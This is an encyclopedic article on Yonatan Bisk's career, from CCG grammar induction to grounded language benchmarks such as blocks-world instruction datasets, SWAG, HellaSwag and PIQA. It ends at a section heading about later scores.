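# Yonatan Bisk: from grammar induction to embodied language research at Carnegie Mellon

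## Bisk's career, posts and collaborators

Yonatan Bisk is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and studies how language connects to perception, action and other people. His doctorate was on grammar induction, which means discovering the syntactic structure of a language from sentences that have not been annotated with it, and his systems learned only from text. Within five years of finishing his doctorate, he was arguing in print that text alone is not enough.

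Bisk explained the change himself in *Great Innovative Idea* (Hunter, 2021), a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. As a doctoral student he wanted to know how much anyone can learn about a language by "overhearing" it, for example that adjectives come before nouns in English and after them in Spanish. He found that this yielded plenty of form but little substance, and he turned to the question of where meaning comes from. The account is retrospective, but a biography in *IC Faculty Candidate Talk* (2019), Georgia Tech's notice for a talk he gave there that March, already gives his thesis results as the motive for his move towards language for robots.

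### Grounding and embodiment

The term "grounding" recurs in Bisk's work after the doctorate. It means connecting words to things outside language, such as objects, images, actions or shared situations. Bisk likes to illustrate it by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Anyone who has held all three can argue for the baseball, because it and the orange are round and roll, or for the banana, because it and the orange have a peel and give when squeezed. In Hunter's post he adds a practical version, in which a person asks whether the oranges will be all right underneath the baseballs in a bag. A useful answer depends on how much weight an orange can take, which people learn by handling oranges and seldom write down.

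An embodied system acts in a physical or simulated world and perceives the results. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), the position paper that sets out Bisk's later view, calls embodiment "situated action taking". A Roomba is embodied in this sense because it drives into a chair leg, registers the bump and turns. It also shows how embodiment differs from grounding. Bisk remarks in the 2021 post that yelling at a Roomba makes the owner feel better but has no effect on the machine, because nothing connects the words to its movements. A program that matches captions to photographs has some grounding but no body. Bisk wants systems with both, which is why he named his research group the CLAW lab, short for Connecting Language to Action and the World.

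### From Texas to Pittsburgh

Bisk took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Texas, though his biographies don't say when, and then a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign under Julia Hockenmaier. His author page in the ACL Anthology, the open archive of computational linguistics papers, lists joint work with Hockenmaier from 2010 onwards. His thesis, *Unsupervised grammar induction with Combinatory Categorial Grammars*, is dated 30 November 2015, and he received the degree that December. Hockenmaier chaired the committee, whose other members were Jason Eisner, Dan Roth and ChengXiang Zhai. In the abstract, Bisk raises the doubt behind his later work as an open question. He asks how much of the path from an idea to a finished sentence a machine can recover from the words alone, and how much depends on context that people share outside language.

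He next worked with Daniel Marcu as a postdoctoral scholar and research associate at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). A joint paper with Marcu suggests that he had arrived by 2016. ISI mentions his post in a news item that looks ahead to a meeting in June 2017, so he was still there in the first half of that year. The item lists his interests as uncovering linguistic structure from raw text, which he had continued to pursue, and learning through grounded interactions, which he had since taken up.

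He then became a postdoc at the University of Washington in Seattle, working with Yejin Choi on common sense. He held that post in March 2019, when he spoke at Georgia Tech. His biographies list these moves in order but without dates. He probably moved to Seattle between mid-2017 and 2018, when his first paper with Choi appeared.

Carnegie Mellon first appears as Bisk's affiliation in November 2019, on *PIQA*, a test of everyday physical knowledge by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019). This is weak evidence of when he started, because academics sometimes list a post they have accepted but not yet taken up. He had taken up the post by July 2020, when *The Return of Lexical Dependencies*, a paper on grammar induction by Zhu, Bisk and Neubig (2020), listed the university's Language Technologies Institute as each author's only affiliation.

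As of December 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's embodied AI faculty page, *People*, still lists Bisk as an assistant professor in the Language Technologies Institute, with a courtesy appointment (a secondary affiliation) in the Robotics Institute. The Robotics Institute's *All RI People* also lists him as courtesy faculty. At the REAL Center, which brings together the university's embodied AI researchers, he handles corporate partnerships, while David Held runs the Robot Learning Days and Oliver Kroemer runs outreach. On his homepage, Bisk tells applicants to choose between language technologies, robotics and machine learning based on curriculum, since the choice does not restrict who can advise them.

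### Microsoft and Meta

Bisk has worked in industrial research twice, at Microsoft Research on vision and language and at Meta on embodied AI. He writes only that he has "held appointments" at both, and his job titles are not in the public record. The affiliations on his papers help date the appointments.

In September 2019, Bisk listed three affiliations on *Robust Navigation with Language Pretraining and Stochastic Sampling* by Li, Li and colleagues (2019): the University of Washington, Microsoft Research AI and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle to which Choi also belonged. Two months later, *PIQA* listed the same three plus Carnegie Mellon. The Georgia Tech biography from March 2019 mentions only Washington, so he may have joined Microsoft between March and September, though a short biography can easily leave out a second job. His speaker's biography for *Invited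 Talk* (2023) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, places Microsoft between Washington and Carnegie Mellon, as if he had held the jobs in succession, but the affiliations overlap on the papers.

By July 2020, Bisk no longer listed Microsoft among his affiliations, but he continued to work with its researchers. On *TACo* by Yang, Bisk and Gao (2021), he lists only Carnegie Mellon, while his two co-authors list Microsoft Research. Microsoft's project page for *Vision and Language Intelligence* lists him with Jianfeng Gao and describes him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, in other words as an outside partner. It is still unclear whether he had earlier been a Microsoft employee or a visitor. Four affiliations at once make a full-time job there less likely but do not rule it out, since authors also list the places where they did the work.

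The Meta appointment is easier to place because he held it alongside his professorship. He listed both Carnegie Mellon and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as his affiliations on *HomeRobot* by Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), a benchmark and software platform for household robots released in June 2023. He listed both again in July 2024 on *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* by Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues (2024), which reports on a competition that used the platform. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* by Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), which followed in December 2024, states in a footnote that Bisk and the first author, Melanie Sclar, did their work at Meta. That paper tests whether language models can keep track of what the characters in a story know and believe. It doesn't involve robots, so "embodied AI" covers only part of what he did at the company.

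The three papers span eighteen months, and a part-time or visiting post would fit them best. His 2026 homepage lists Meta with ISI, Washington and Microsoft. His posts at those three ended years ago, which suggests that the Meta post has ended too.

### Collaborators

Bisk has tended to keep working with his collaborators after changing posts. The subjects of their joint papers give a fair idea of what each collaborator contributed, though author lists don't show exactly who did what.

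Hockenmaier brought Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) to the collaboration. In CCG, each word has a category that specifies what it combines with, on which side, and what results. Their first joint paper, in 2010, was on parsing with such grammars. By 2013 they had a statistical model that induced CCG grammars from text in which each word was tagged with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They kept publishing together after Bisk left Illinois. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier set a system the task of drawing inferences from several sentences at once. The task emphasized knowledge of everyday events, which was already close to Bisk's later work in Seattle.

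Bisk, Deniz Yuret and Marcu published *Natural Language Communication with Robots* in 2016. It was Bisk's first paper on embodied language, now his main subject. Bisk and Marcu were also co-authors that year on a neural model for finding structure in unlabeled text, so Bisk's time at ISI included work on both grammar induction and embodied language.

Choi brought a research programme on common sense, and Rowan Zellers contributed much of the method for testing it. With Bisk, they built commonsense benchmarks, which are test sets of questions about everyday situations that people answer easily. Zellers was first author of *SWAG* (2018) and *HellaSwag* (2019). Both relied on adversarial filtering, which keeps the machine-written wrong answers that current models fail to detect. Bisk led the work on *PIQA*. Choi was still working with him in December 2024, as a co-author of the theory-of-mind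 paper from Meta.

Gao worked with Bisk on vision. He co-wrote the 2019 navigation paper, about agents that follow written directions through a building. Li and colleagues used a pretrained language model to read the directions and let the agent act on its own sampled choices during training, so that it learned to recover from mistakes. This raised the best success rate on the Room-to-Room benchmark, weighted by path length, from 47% to 53%. *TACo*, from 2021, is about matching video clips to text. Yang and colleagues noticed that nouns and verbs are more likely than function words to correspond to something on the screen, so they built each word's syntactic class into the training objective. This small change put the word classes of Bisk's doctoral work to use in a system that learns from video. Asli Celikyilmaz, another co-author of the navigation paper, worked with Bisk at Microsoft, where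 she was in 2019, and at Meta, where she was by 2024.

Jesse Thomason shares Bisk's interest in robots that hold a conversation. He led the collection of the human dialogues that *RMM* (Roman Roman, Bisk and colleagues, 2020) used to train two agents, one that moves through a house and asks questions and one that answers them. For *Shifting the Baseline* (2019), Thomason, Daniel Gordon and Bisk tested models on tasks that combine language with vision, but gave each model only one of the two. These models beat published baselines by up to 29 percentage points. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence of grounding unless someone has also checked how well a model does with only language or only vision.

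Bisk returned to grammar at Carnegie Mellon through his work with Graham Neubig and Hao Zhu. After the 2020 paper, the three joined Ruisi Su and others on *Dependency Induction Through the Lens of Visual Perception* (2021), which used word concreteness and cues from images to help a system discover which words depend on which. Concreteness improved the accuracy of those links by more than 50% over the best models trained on text alone. This paper connects the two halves of his career more directly than any of his others. Zhu and Neubig later worked with him on social interaction between language agents.

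So Yeon Min works on agents that carry out household tasks from a dialogue. In *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022), Min, Zhu and colleagues argued that training such agents to imitate recorded demonstrations gives misleading results because the trained agents take spurious actions. They argued for evaluating agents by whether they reach the goal. Min and Bisk also studied how a language model can detect that a tool has returned a wrong answer without reporting an error.

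Emma Strubell has written three papers with Bisk, all with Jared Fernandez as first author and none specifically about grounding. Two are about the time and energy needed to run language models. *The Framework Tax* (2023) showed that faster chips and leaner models often fail to shorten waiting times, because the deep-learning software becomes the bottleneck. Their 2025 study of energy use found that the right combination of optimisations can cut consumption by up to 73%, and that common estimates based on the number of arithmetic operations are far too low. *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models* (2024) found that training a model further on newer text, to keep its knowledge up to date, can work better when it concentrates on the layers that respond most strongly to new or updated information.

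### Workshops, service and awards

Bisk also worked to create venues for research combining language and robotics. In 2017 he co-edited the proceedings of the First Workshop on Language Grounding for Robotics with Mohit Bansal, Cynthia Matuszek, Jacob Andreas and Yoav Artzi. In 2019 he co-edited the proceedings of a combined workshop on spatial language and robotics with Archna Bhatia, Parisa Kordjamshidi and Thomason. In a talk at Georgia Tech that spring, he presented a plan to make the field, which he called "RoboNLP", a core part of language research. Andreas and Thomason also worked with him on *Experience Grounds Language* in 2020.

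In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, chose Bisk as one of the 46 inaugural members of its Future of Computing Academy. According to ISI, the society describes membership as a commitment rather than an honour. By 2019 he was active in the academy's initiatives on diversity and inclusion, education and the future of work. Amazon gave him a research award in its fall 2024 cycle for a project on "Useful, Safe, and Robust Multiturn Interactions with LLMs". The awards consist of unrestricted funds and credits for Amazon's cloud services.

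## Learning grammar from text alone

For his doctorate, Bisk tested how much syntax a machine can learn from sentences alone. In *HDP-CCG*, a lecture from his time at Illinois, Bisk (2013) introduced the task with four short English sentences, including "I ate chocolate cake" and "she drank juice". An English speaker immediately sees that the word order is subject, verb, object. The next slide showed the same sentences in Hebrew, with question marks in place of the rules. The machine starts in roughly the same position as a viewer who knows no Hebrew.

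The practical motive was the shortage of treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have annotated with their grammatical structure. An ordinary parser learns from a treebank, and many languages have none. Researchers in grammar induction mostly work on languages that have a treebank, so they can hide the annotation during training and use it afterwards to score the result.

### A grammar stored in the words

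Most induction systems of the time produced dependency trees, which link each word to its head, the word it depends on. Without labels, these trees don't show how the two words are related. Phrase-structure grammars label their phrases, but when a system induces the labels itself, they are arbitrary symbols such as X6 and X32. Bisk and Hockenmaier used CCG because its categories have a fixed interpretation.

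Bisk and Hockenmaier (2013), in their talk on *An HDP Model for Inducing Combinatory Categorial Grammars*, took "She ate crunchy granola" as their example. Their version of CCG has two basic categories, N for nouns and noun phrases and S for sentences. Every other category is a function. A forward slash means that the word looks for its argument on the right, and a backslash means that it looks on the left. "She" and "granola" are both N. "Crunchy" is N/N, a word that takes a noun on its right and returns a noun. "Ate" is (S\N)/N, a word that takes a noun on its right, then another on its left, and returns a sentence. The derivation has three steps:

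1. "Crunchy" (N/N) combines with "granola" (N) to give "crunchy granola" (N).
2. "Ate" ((S\N)/N) combines with "crunchy granola" (N) to give "ate crunchy granola" (S\N).
3. "She" (N) combines with "ate crunchy granola" (S\N) to give a sentence (S).

The same steps also give the dependencies, since "ate" took "She" and "granola" as arguments and "crunchy" modified "granola". The categories also encode word order. A Spanish adjective normally follows its noun, so its category is N\N instead of N/N. Anyone who can read the notation can therefore check the learned lexicon to see whether the system got the language's basic word order right.

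### Generating categories and weighing them

The paper behind the talk, by Bisk and Hockenmaier (2013), restates the algorithm they published in 2012, which starts from text with part-of-speech tags and a small amount of prior knowledge. Nouns, pronouns, numerals and determiners may be N, verbs may be S, and coordinating conjunctions such as "and" get a category of their own. Two rules then generate the other categories. The argument rule lets a word that is not a noun or conjunction take an adjacent N as its argument. The modifier rule lets almost any word modify a neighbour that is an N, an S or another modifier.

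In "The man ate quickly", the first round gives "ate" the category S\N because there is a noun to its left. "The" becomes N/N and "quickly" becomes S\S, a modifier of the verb before it. These categories are correct, but the same rules also allow "man" to modify "ate" and "ate" to modify "man". In the second round, a verb that is already S\N and has a noun on its right can become (S\N)/N, the category "ate" needs in the granola sentence. An adjective separates the verb from its object in that sentence, but the system attached categories to tags rather than individual words, so it could learn the transitive pattern from "she drank juice" and apply it to every past-tense verb. Bisk and Hockenmaier capped categories at two arguments to limit the number of candidates.

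The resulting lexicon allows words far too many categories, so the system uses expectation-maximisation to estimate which are probable, without access to any correct parses. In the expectation step, it finds every parse that the lexicon allows for each training sentence, weights the parses by their current probability, and adds up how often each rule and category occurs. In the maximisation step, it resets the probabilities to match those weighted counts, and then it repeats both steps. A category that fits into good parses of many different sentences, such as N/N for adjectives, gains probability with each repetition, while a category that helps in only a few sentences loses it.

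### Sharing evidence between categories

CCG has many categories, and most are rare in any corpus of modest size. The 2012 model gave zero probability to anything absent from its training data, and Bisk and Hockenmaier had compensated for this by giving extra weight to the best-scoring parses. They made two changes in their 2013 model.

The first concerned what the model has to predict. The 2012 version generated the two halves of a phrase one after the other. But CCG's rules are so restrictive that both halves can be determined from the category of the whole phrase, the category of the argument and the rule that joined the halves. The new model therefore predicts a single category at each branching point, while a comparable phrase-structure model has to predict a pair.

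The second change was a hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), a statistical model in which many specific distributions share a general one. Bisk explained it in his lecture with verbs that take two objects, such as "threw" in "threw him a ball". They are too rare for a reliable estimate of which words belong to the class. The model assumes that they resemble verbs in general and departs from that assumption only as evidence accumulates. The same holds for the arguments that each category takes. Roughly, the estimated probability of argument Y under parent category P is

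(C(P,Y) + αβ(Y)) / (C(P) + α)

where C(P,Y) is the number of times the two have occurred together, C(P) is the total for the parent, β(Y) is how common Y is across the whole grammar, and α sets how much the general pattern counts. With no observations, the estimate is simply β(Y). With thousands, the parent's own counts take over. The actual training formula uses differences of digamma functions instead of this ratio, which pushes rare outcomes down further.

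Bisk and Hockenmaier tested the model on ten corpora in nine languages against entries to the PASCAL Challenge, a 2012 grammar induction competition. They trained on sentences of up to 15 words without punctuation. The scores below are the percentage of words attached to the correct head in sentences of up to ten words, averaged over the ten corpora.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New model without sharing | 50.9 |
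| Bisk and Hockenmaier's 2012 entry | 54.2 |
| Blunsom and Cohn's dependency-based system | 55.2 |
| Best of the three other entries on each corpus | 62.3 |
| New model with sharing (HDP) | 64.5 |

Sharing added almost 14 points. It helped most where the unshared model was weakest, raising Arabic from 41.6 to 66.4 and Basque from 29.6 to 50.6. The 64.5 average slightly overstates the result because it uses the best of four values of α for each corpus. With the best single value for every corpus, the average is 62.5, about level with the composite of the three rivals. Slovene was the clearest failure, at 54.2 against 65.6 for the best competitor. Bisk and Hockenmaier attribute much of this to the treebank, which often treats one sentence as several independent ones, while their system had to return a single tree.

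The HDP model's advantage was on longer sentences. A dependency system by Tahira Naseem and colleagues, which started with thirteen universal rules of grammar, scored 71.9 on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words but 50.4 on those of up to twenty. The HDP model's score fell only from 68.2 to 64.2. When trained on the longer sentences, it matched the Naseem system's 71.9 on the short ones, with much less prior knowledge.

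The induced lexicons were also sensible. The system put most adjectives before the noun in English and after it in Arabic. It also picked up that English verbs usually took a subject in newspaper text but often did not in speech to young children. The results were worse for Japanese, where the system let case markers absorb their nouns, which left most verbs without arguments and led it to treat adjectives as modifiers of verbs.

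### Checking the labels

A parser can attach a word to the right head but give it the wrong grammatical role. In *Probing the Linguistic Strengths and Limitations of Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2015) give the example of a parse of "I saw her from afar" that treats "I" as an adverb and "from afar" as an object. The most lenient standard measure counts three of the parse's four links as correct, but their own measure counts none because it requires the correct category and argument slot as well as the correct pair of words.

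On this stricter test, against a CCG version of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank, the 2013 model scored 34.5 out of 100. Adding punctuation and individual words and allowing a third argument raised the score to 37.1. The two systems scored 60.6 and 64.9 when labels and direction were ignored. A parser trained on annotated sentences of the same length scored 80.3 on the stricter test (Bisk, Christodoulopoulos and Hockenmaier, 2015, *Labeled Grammar Induction with Minimal Supervision*).

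The improved system gave nouns the right category about three times in four, and did nearly as well on the words that modify them from the left. It gave the right category to only 22% of intransitive verbs and 26% of transitive ones. It did even worse on possessives, relative pronouns, auxiliaries and verbs with two objects. Some of the models had the categories for these words available, but none used them in its preferred parse of any sentence. The system could parse "The woman won an award", but in "The woman has won an award" it labeled "has" as the main verb, "won" as an adverb and "an" as a preposition.

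Better statistics might not fix the cause of some of these errors. "The woman at the company laughed" and "The woman's company grew" have the same pattern of links between their nouns, but the head is "woman" in the first and "company" in the second. People know that women laugh and companies grow. Bisk and Hockenmaier wrote that without such knowledge "there is no signal for the learner". Widening the grammar didn't help either. Only 36% of the 133 categories in their largest lexicon were valid for English, and the lexicon still missed almost 70% of the category types that English needs.

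They proposed adding a semantic signal, perhaps from grounding or from a task outside parsing. They also mentioned a solution they called simpler, in which a linguist or treebank supplies categories for some words or tags.

### Taking away the tags

All of these results depend on part-of-speech tags, which come from human analysis. Labeling "crunchy" as an adjective already groups it with "green" and "large". The seed rules then specify which labels are nouns and verbs, so the 2013 model learned from more than text alone.

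For the thesis, Bisk wanted to remove this dependence, and the short paper with Christos Christodoulopoulos and Hockenmaier reports the experiment. They replaced the tags with clusters of words that a program had grouped by context and form. The parser still had to know which clusters were nouns and which were verbs, so they labelled the three most frequent words in each cluster as noun, verb or other and gave the cluster the majority label. For English, with 36 clusters, they labelled about a hundred words. They took these labels from existing tags as a substitute for those a native speaker would provide.

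The strict score fell from 37.1 to 26.0 in English and from 15.6 to 10.3 in Chinese. Across the ten PASCAL corpora, attachment accuracy on sentences of up to fifteen words fell from 59.4 to 38.4. So a good part of the syntax that the earlier system seemed to discover had depended on the tags. Over all sentence lengths, Bisk and colleagues still did slightly better on average than the best baselines that worked from raw text, by 34.2 to 31.8, but their results varied widely, and on Czech, the largest corpus, they scored 9.5 against 33.2. They suspected that word forms were part of the problem, because languages with many endings did badly and their method made only crude use of prefixes and suffixes.

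### Using the grammar to answer questions

A parser might disagree with a treebank and still be useful. For example, "in 2014" can attach to several places in "Google acquired Nest in 2014" without changing what happened. *Evaluating Induced CCG Parsers on Grounded Semantic Parsing* (Bisk, Reddy and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested whether induced grammars could help a system answer questions from Freebase, a large database of facts.

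They took about 93,000 sentences from the web and removed one named entity from each, as in "Google acquired ____ which was founded in Palo Alto". They then converted the parser's output into a database query, whose first answer had to match the missing name. In this example, the query must look for a company that Google bought and that was founded in Palo Alto, so it will be wrong if the parser attaches the relative clause to Google.

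| System | All sentences | Two entities | Three entities | Four entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based baseline, no parser | 31.4 | 34.1 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| Unsupervised parser | 24.8 | 27.7 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| Parser with categories for 200 words | 28.4 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 18.7 |
| Fully supervised parser | 30.9 | 32.7 | 29.0 | 20.2 |

These are corrected figures. In the original version, an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the list that the database returned. Bisk and colleagues concluded that induced grammars capture more useful structure than the words alone, but the corrected scores hardly support this. The unsupervised parser beat the word-based baseline only on sentences with four entities, by 0.3 points, or roughly two answers across about 600 sentences. It reached 80% of the supervised parser's overall score, but the supervised parser also scored below the baseline.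 Syntax helped on this test only when the sentences were complicated and the parses were good.

The third row is more relevant to Bisk's later work. Restricting 200 common English words to their usual categories raised the strict parsing score from 37.1 to 53.5 and closed more than half of the gap with the supervised parser in question answering.

### "How much form and how little substance"

In the 2021 post published by Hunter, Bisk said he changed direction because of "how much form and how little substance was achievable". He added that it took him a while to feel comfortable in the new area and to acknowledge the limits of his earlier work.

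His results support the second half of that phrase better than the first. The system learned basic word order in many languages, which is form in the sense he meant, but it needed tags to do so and got most English verbs wrong under strict scoring. On substance, the parser was worse than a simple word-based method at recovering facts from sentences, and avoiding several of its errors would have required knowing what women and companies do.

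Bisk's findings gave him a good reason to look beyond text, but they didn't show that the missing knowledge had to come from perception or action, or that models could learn nothing more from text. A short list of word categories, which contains no experience of the world, made up for much of the loss. The experiments also tested only one family of models, on short sentences and with little data by later standards. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) describes newer language models that learn hierarchical structure during self-supervised training and perform competitively on unsupervised parsing.

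### Return to the problem at Carnegie Mellon

Bisk returned to grammar induction in 2020 with Zhu and Neubig, and sparse data was again the obstacle. They wanted one model to learn both phrases and dependencies, because each can correct errors in the other. In "the dog is chasing the cat of my neighbor's", a dependency model might attach "of my neighbor's" to "chasing". A model that also identifies "the cat of my neighbor's" as a phrase won't make that mistake.

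A lexicalised grammar combines phrases and dependencies by marking each phrase with its head word, so that "is chasing the cat" becomes a verb phrase headed by "chasing". This multiplies the number of possible rules by the size of the vocabulary, leaving too many to estimate reliably by counting. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to compute the probabilities from vectors representing words and categories, so that what the network learns about one rule also applies to rules with similar words and categories. The HDP had addressed the same problem through a shared base distribution. In several settings, the joint model did better on both phrases and dependencies than systems built for only one of them.

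A year later, Su and colleagues added information from outside the text to this model. They used people's ratings of how concrete common English words are, meaning how far each word refers to something perceptible. On a scale from 0 to 1, "fans" scores 0.94 and "observe" 0.53. The model got a bonus for choosing a concrete word as the root, the word on which the rest of the sentence depends. In a caption about fans observing a basketball game, the text-only model chose "observing" and the new one correctly chose "fans".

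Su and colleagues report a gain of over 50% in dependency accuracy. Their abstract and introduction don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score, but the wording suggests a proportion, which would be a rise from, say, 30 to 45.

The kind of text also matters. The training and test sentences were image captions, many of which are noun phrases headed by the word for a visible object. The root of a newspaper sentence is usually a verb, so the same preference could make parsing worse there. People supplied the concreteness ratings, as they had supplied the tags, so this part of the model used no images. Images came in through a separate component, in which a vision-and-language model identified the action and participants in each picture and rewarded parses that grouped the matching words. That component improved the recovery of phrases and, combined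 with the concreteness ratings, raised the phrase score by 12% over the 2020 model.

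## Grounding and common sense before Carnegie Mellon

After his thesis, Bisk needed a way to measure grounding. In his first attempt, at ISI, a model had to move an object to the place a person described. In Seattle, he and Choi's group wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

### Moving blocks on request

In *Natural Language Communication with Robots*, Bisk, Yuret and Marcu (2016) used a simulated table with up to 20 blocks. Blocks were an old setting for research on giving machines instructions in ordinary language, going back to a program Terry Winograd wrote in the early 1970s. Most later work on instructing robots relied on small vocabularies and fixed templates, but Bisk and his co-authors wanted to work with the language people use with each other.

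They reduced handwritten digits to at most 20 pixels and replaced each pixel with a block marked with a company logo or a number. A program scrambled the blocks one move at a time and then played the moves backwards, so each sequence ended in a recognizable digit. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw the table before and after a move and wrote what they would tell another person to do. One worker wrote "place the nvidia block east of the hp block". Another described the same move as "coca cola, hp, nvidia", which makes sense only to someone who can see that the first two blocks are already in a row. The dataset contains 16,767 instructions.

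The model received an instruction and the coordinates of every block, and predicted which block to move and where to put it. The error was the distance, in block lengths, between the predicted and correct final positions. One version of the model turned each instruction into a block, a reference block and a direction, such as "Adidas, BMW, right", and a fixed rule converted these into coordinates. An end-to-end version learned its own internal representation from its errors.

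Bisk and his co-authors also collected a smaller set of instructions for blank blocks, which people could identify only by position. The table gives the average error for the final position.

| | Labelled blocks | Blank blocks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Model with fixed scheme | 0.98 | 5.57 |
| End-to-end model | 1.05 | 3.70 |
| Always placing the block in the centre | 3.43 | 4.06 |

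The fixed-scheme model picked the right block 98% of the time when the blocks had labels, but only 10% of the time when they were blank, which was no better than guessing. The smaller training set for blank blocks doesn't explain the drop, because when Bisk and colleagues cut the labelled training set to the same size, the average error rose only to 1.35.

A model can identify a block with a logo by matching a word in the instruction to an entry in a list. To find a blank block described as "the block closest to the top left corner", it has to compare the instruction with the layout of the table. The models therefore did well on the part of the task that needed the least grounding. Tan and Bansal (2017) studied the blank blocks separately and designed new models for them.

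In *Learning Interpretable Spatial Operations in a Rich 3D Blocks World*, Bisk, Shih and colleagues (2017) made the scenes less tidy. People around the laboratory and their children built whatever they liked, including an elephant with a curved trunk, and could place blocks at any position and angle. The 12,975 new instructions introduced words such as "mirror", "balance" and "clockwise". The model chose among 32 spatial operations learned from the data. These operations changed near the edge of the table, where there was less room to move, whereas "right" on a grid can be a fixed distance.

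The average error was 1.15 block lengths on the new data and 0.80 on the old. Some of the worst errors came from instructions that referred to a pattern instead of a named block. One called for a block in the middle left of an "emerging 3x3 grid". At that point the grid existed mainly in the speaker's plan, and the model missed by 6.4 block lengths.

### SWAG and adversarial filtering

A multiple-choice test is easier to score at scale than a construction task, but people who write wrong answers tend to have habits of length and wording that a model can use to pick the right answer without understanding the question. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had a machine write the wrong answers and then filtered out the easy ones.

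Each of their 113,000 questions began with a video caption and the subject of the next caption, and the model chose among four endings. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending has her set her fingers on the keys, and a wrong one has her sit on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. They produced the wrong endings in five steps:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 endings for each context, and nine of these served as the first set of wrong answers.
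2. A program split the questions at random and trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the other 20%, the program found wrong endings that the classifier rejected easily. It replaced two per question with endings from the pool that the classifier scored as more likely to be real.
4. The program repeated the second and third steps with new splits until the classifier's accuracy, which began at about 60%, was close to chance.
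5. Workers saw the real ending among five of the surviving machine-written ones. Their judgments removed endings that were gibberish or better than the real one, and three wrong answers remained.

The classifier used only features of style, such as length and word choice. If the method worked, a model would need to understand the situation to answer. People scored 88% and the best model 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. But a model that saw only the endings still scored about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle clues probably remained.

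### BERT and HellaSwag

BERT, a language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. The *New York Times* ran the headline "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence". In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), again including Bisk, investigated how BERT had achieved its SWAG score.

They first removed the context, so BERT had to choose from the endings alone. Its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored with the full text in order. BERT could do this because it had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text.

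SWAG's weak point was the language model that wrote its wrong endings. Even with BERT as the filter, BERT's accuracy stayed at about 75% or higher on those endings, but it fell below 30% on endings written by GPT, an early OpenAI model.

For HellaSwag they therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them. They also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and chose two-sentence endings for these. Endings of this length were long enough for GPT to produce nonsense that people noticed but BERT often failed to detect. On the resulting 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6%, BERT 47.3% and every other model below 42%.

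BERT's score was low partly by design, since BERT had been used to select the test's wrong answers. Better evidence that it lacked general common sense is that it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, although both tests involve predicting what happens next. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time that human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card, unless algorithms improved. They expected someone to solve HellaSwag eventually and proposed using stronger models to build a new version each time one was solved.

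### Answering without looking

Tasks that combined language with images had the same problem. For *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk retrained existing systems with either the language or the images blanked out.

One of the tasks was Embodied Question Answering, in which an agent moves through a simulated house to answer a question about it. Given the right views of the house, the full model answered 64.0% of questions correctly. A model that received only the question answered 48.8% correctly, because it could use patterns in the data, such as half of all bathtubs being grey. Thomason and his co-authors reported this as a 29-point gain over always giving the most common answer, which scored 19.8%. They supplied that baseline because the original benchmark had none for question answering alone.

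In a navigation task, an agent that read the directions but had no visual input reached its goal in unfamiliar buildings 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model. The directions and the usual shape of a route were enough to produce sensible paths. Vision gave the full model no advantage, even though the task appeared to ground language in vision. Thomason and colleagues therefore recommended testing every new model with each input removed.

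Sometimes the training method was at fault rather than the benchmark. When they trained the navigation agents on their own choices instead of only on correct routes, the full model reached 21.8% and the blind one 13.9%. Careful design can also make a task depend on perception. On a third benchmark, whose designers had randomized the scenes so that no answer was more likely than another, models with one input stayed within two points of the 41.7% baseline, while the full model scored 88.3%.

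### PIQA and what people leave unwritten

Bisk and colleagues designed *PIQA*, which has no images, to find out how much physical knowledge a model could get from text. Each question gives a goal and two written solutions. In one question, the goal is to find something lost on a carpet. One solution is to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a solid seal and turn it on, and the other is to cover it with a hair net instead. The hair net is right because it lets air through and catches the object.

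Bisk and his co-authors expected models trained on text to struggle because of reporting bias, the tendency of people not to write down what everyone knows. For example, people rarely write that eyeshadow shouldn't be applied with a toothpick. The bias also affected the workers who wrote the questions. Without prompting, they kept returning to forks, knives and hammers, so the researchers gave them craft projects from the website Instructables for inspiration. The researchers then filtered out questions that simple classifiers could answer from BERT's internal representations.

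People scored 94.9%, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 77.1%. Guessing would score about 50%. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differed by only one or two words, which made it easy to trace errors to particular words. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the changed word was "spoon" and 75% when it was "water", which has many more uses. It was close to chance on "before", "after", "top" and "bottom".

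Bisk and his co-authors warned that matching human scores through heavy training on similar data would be "very much *not the point*", because knowledge should come from interaction with the world.

### Later scores, flaws and leaks

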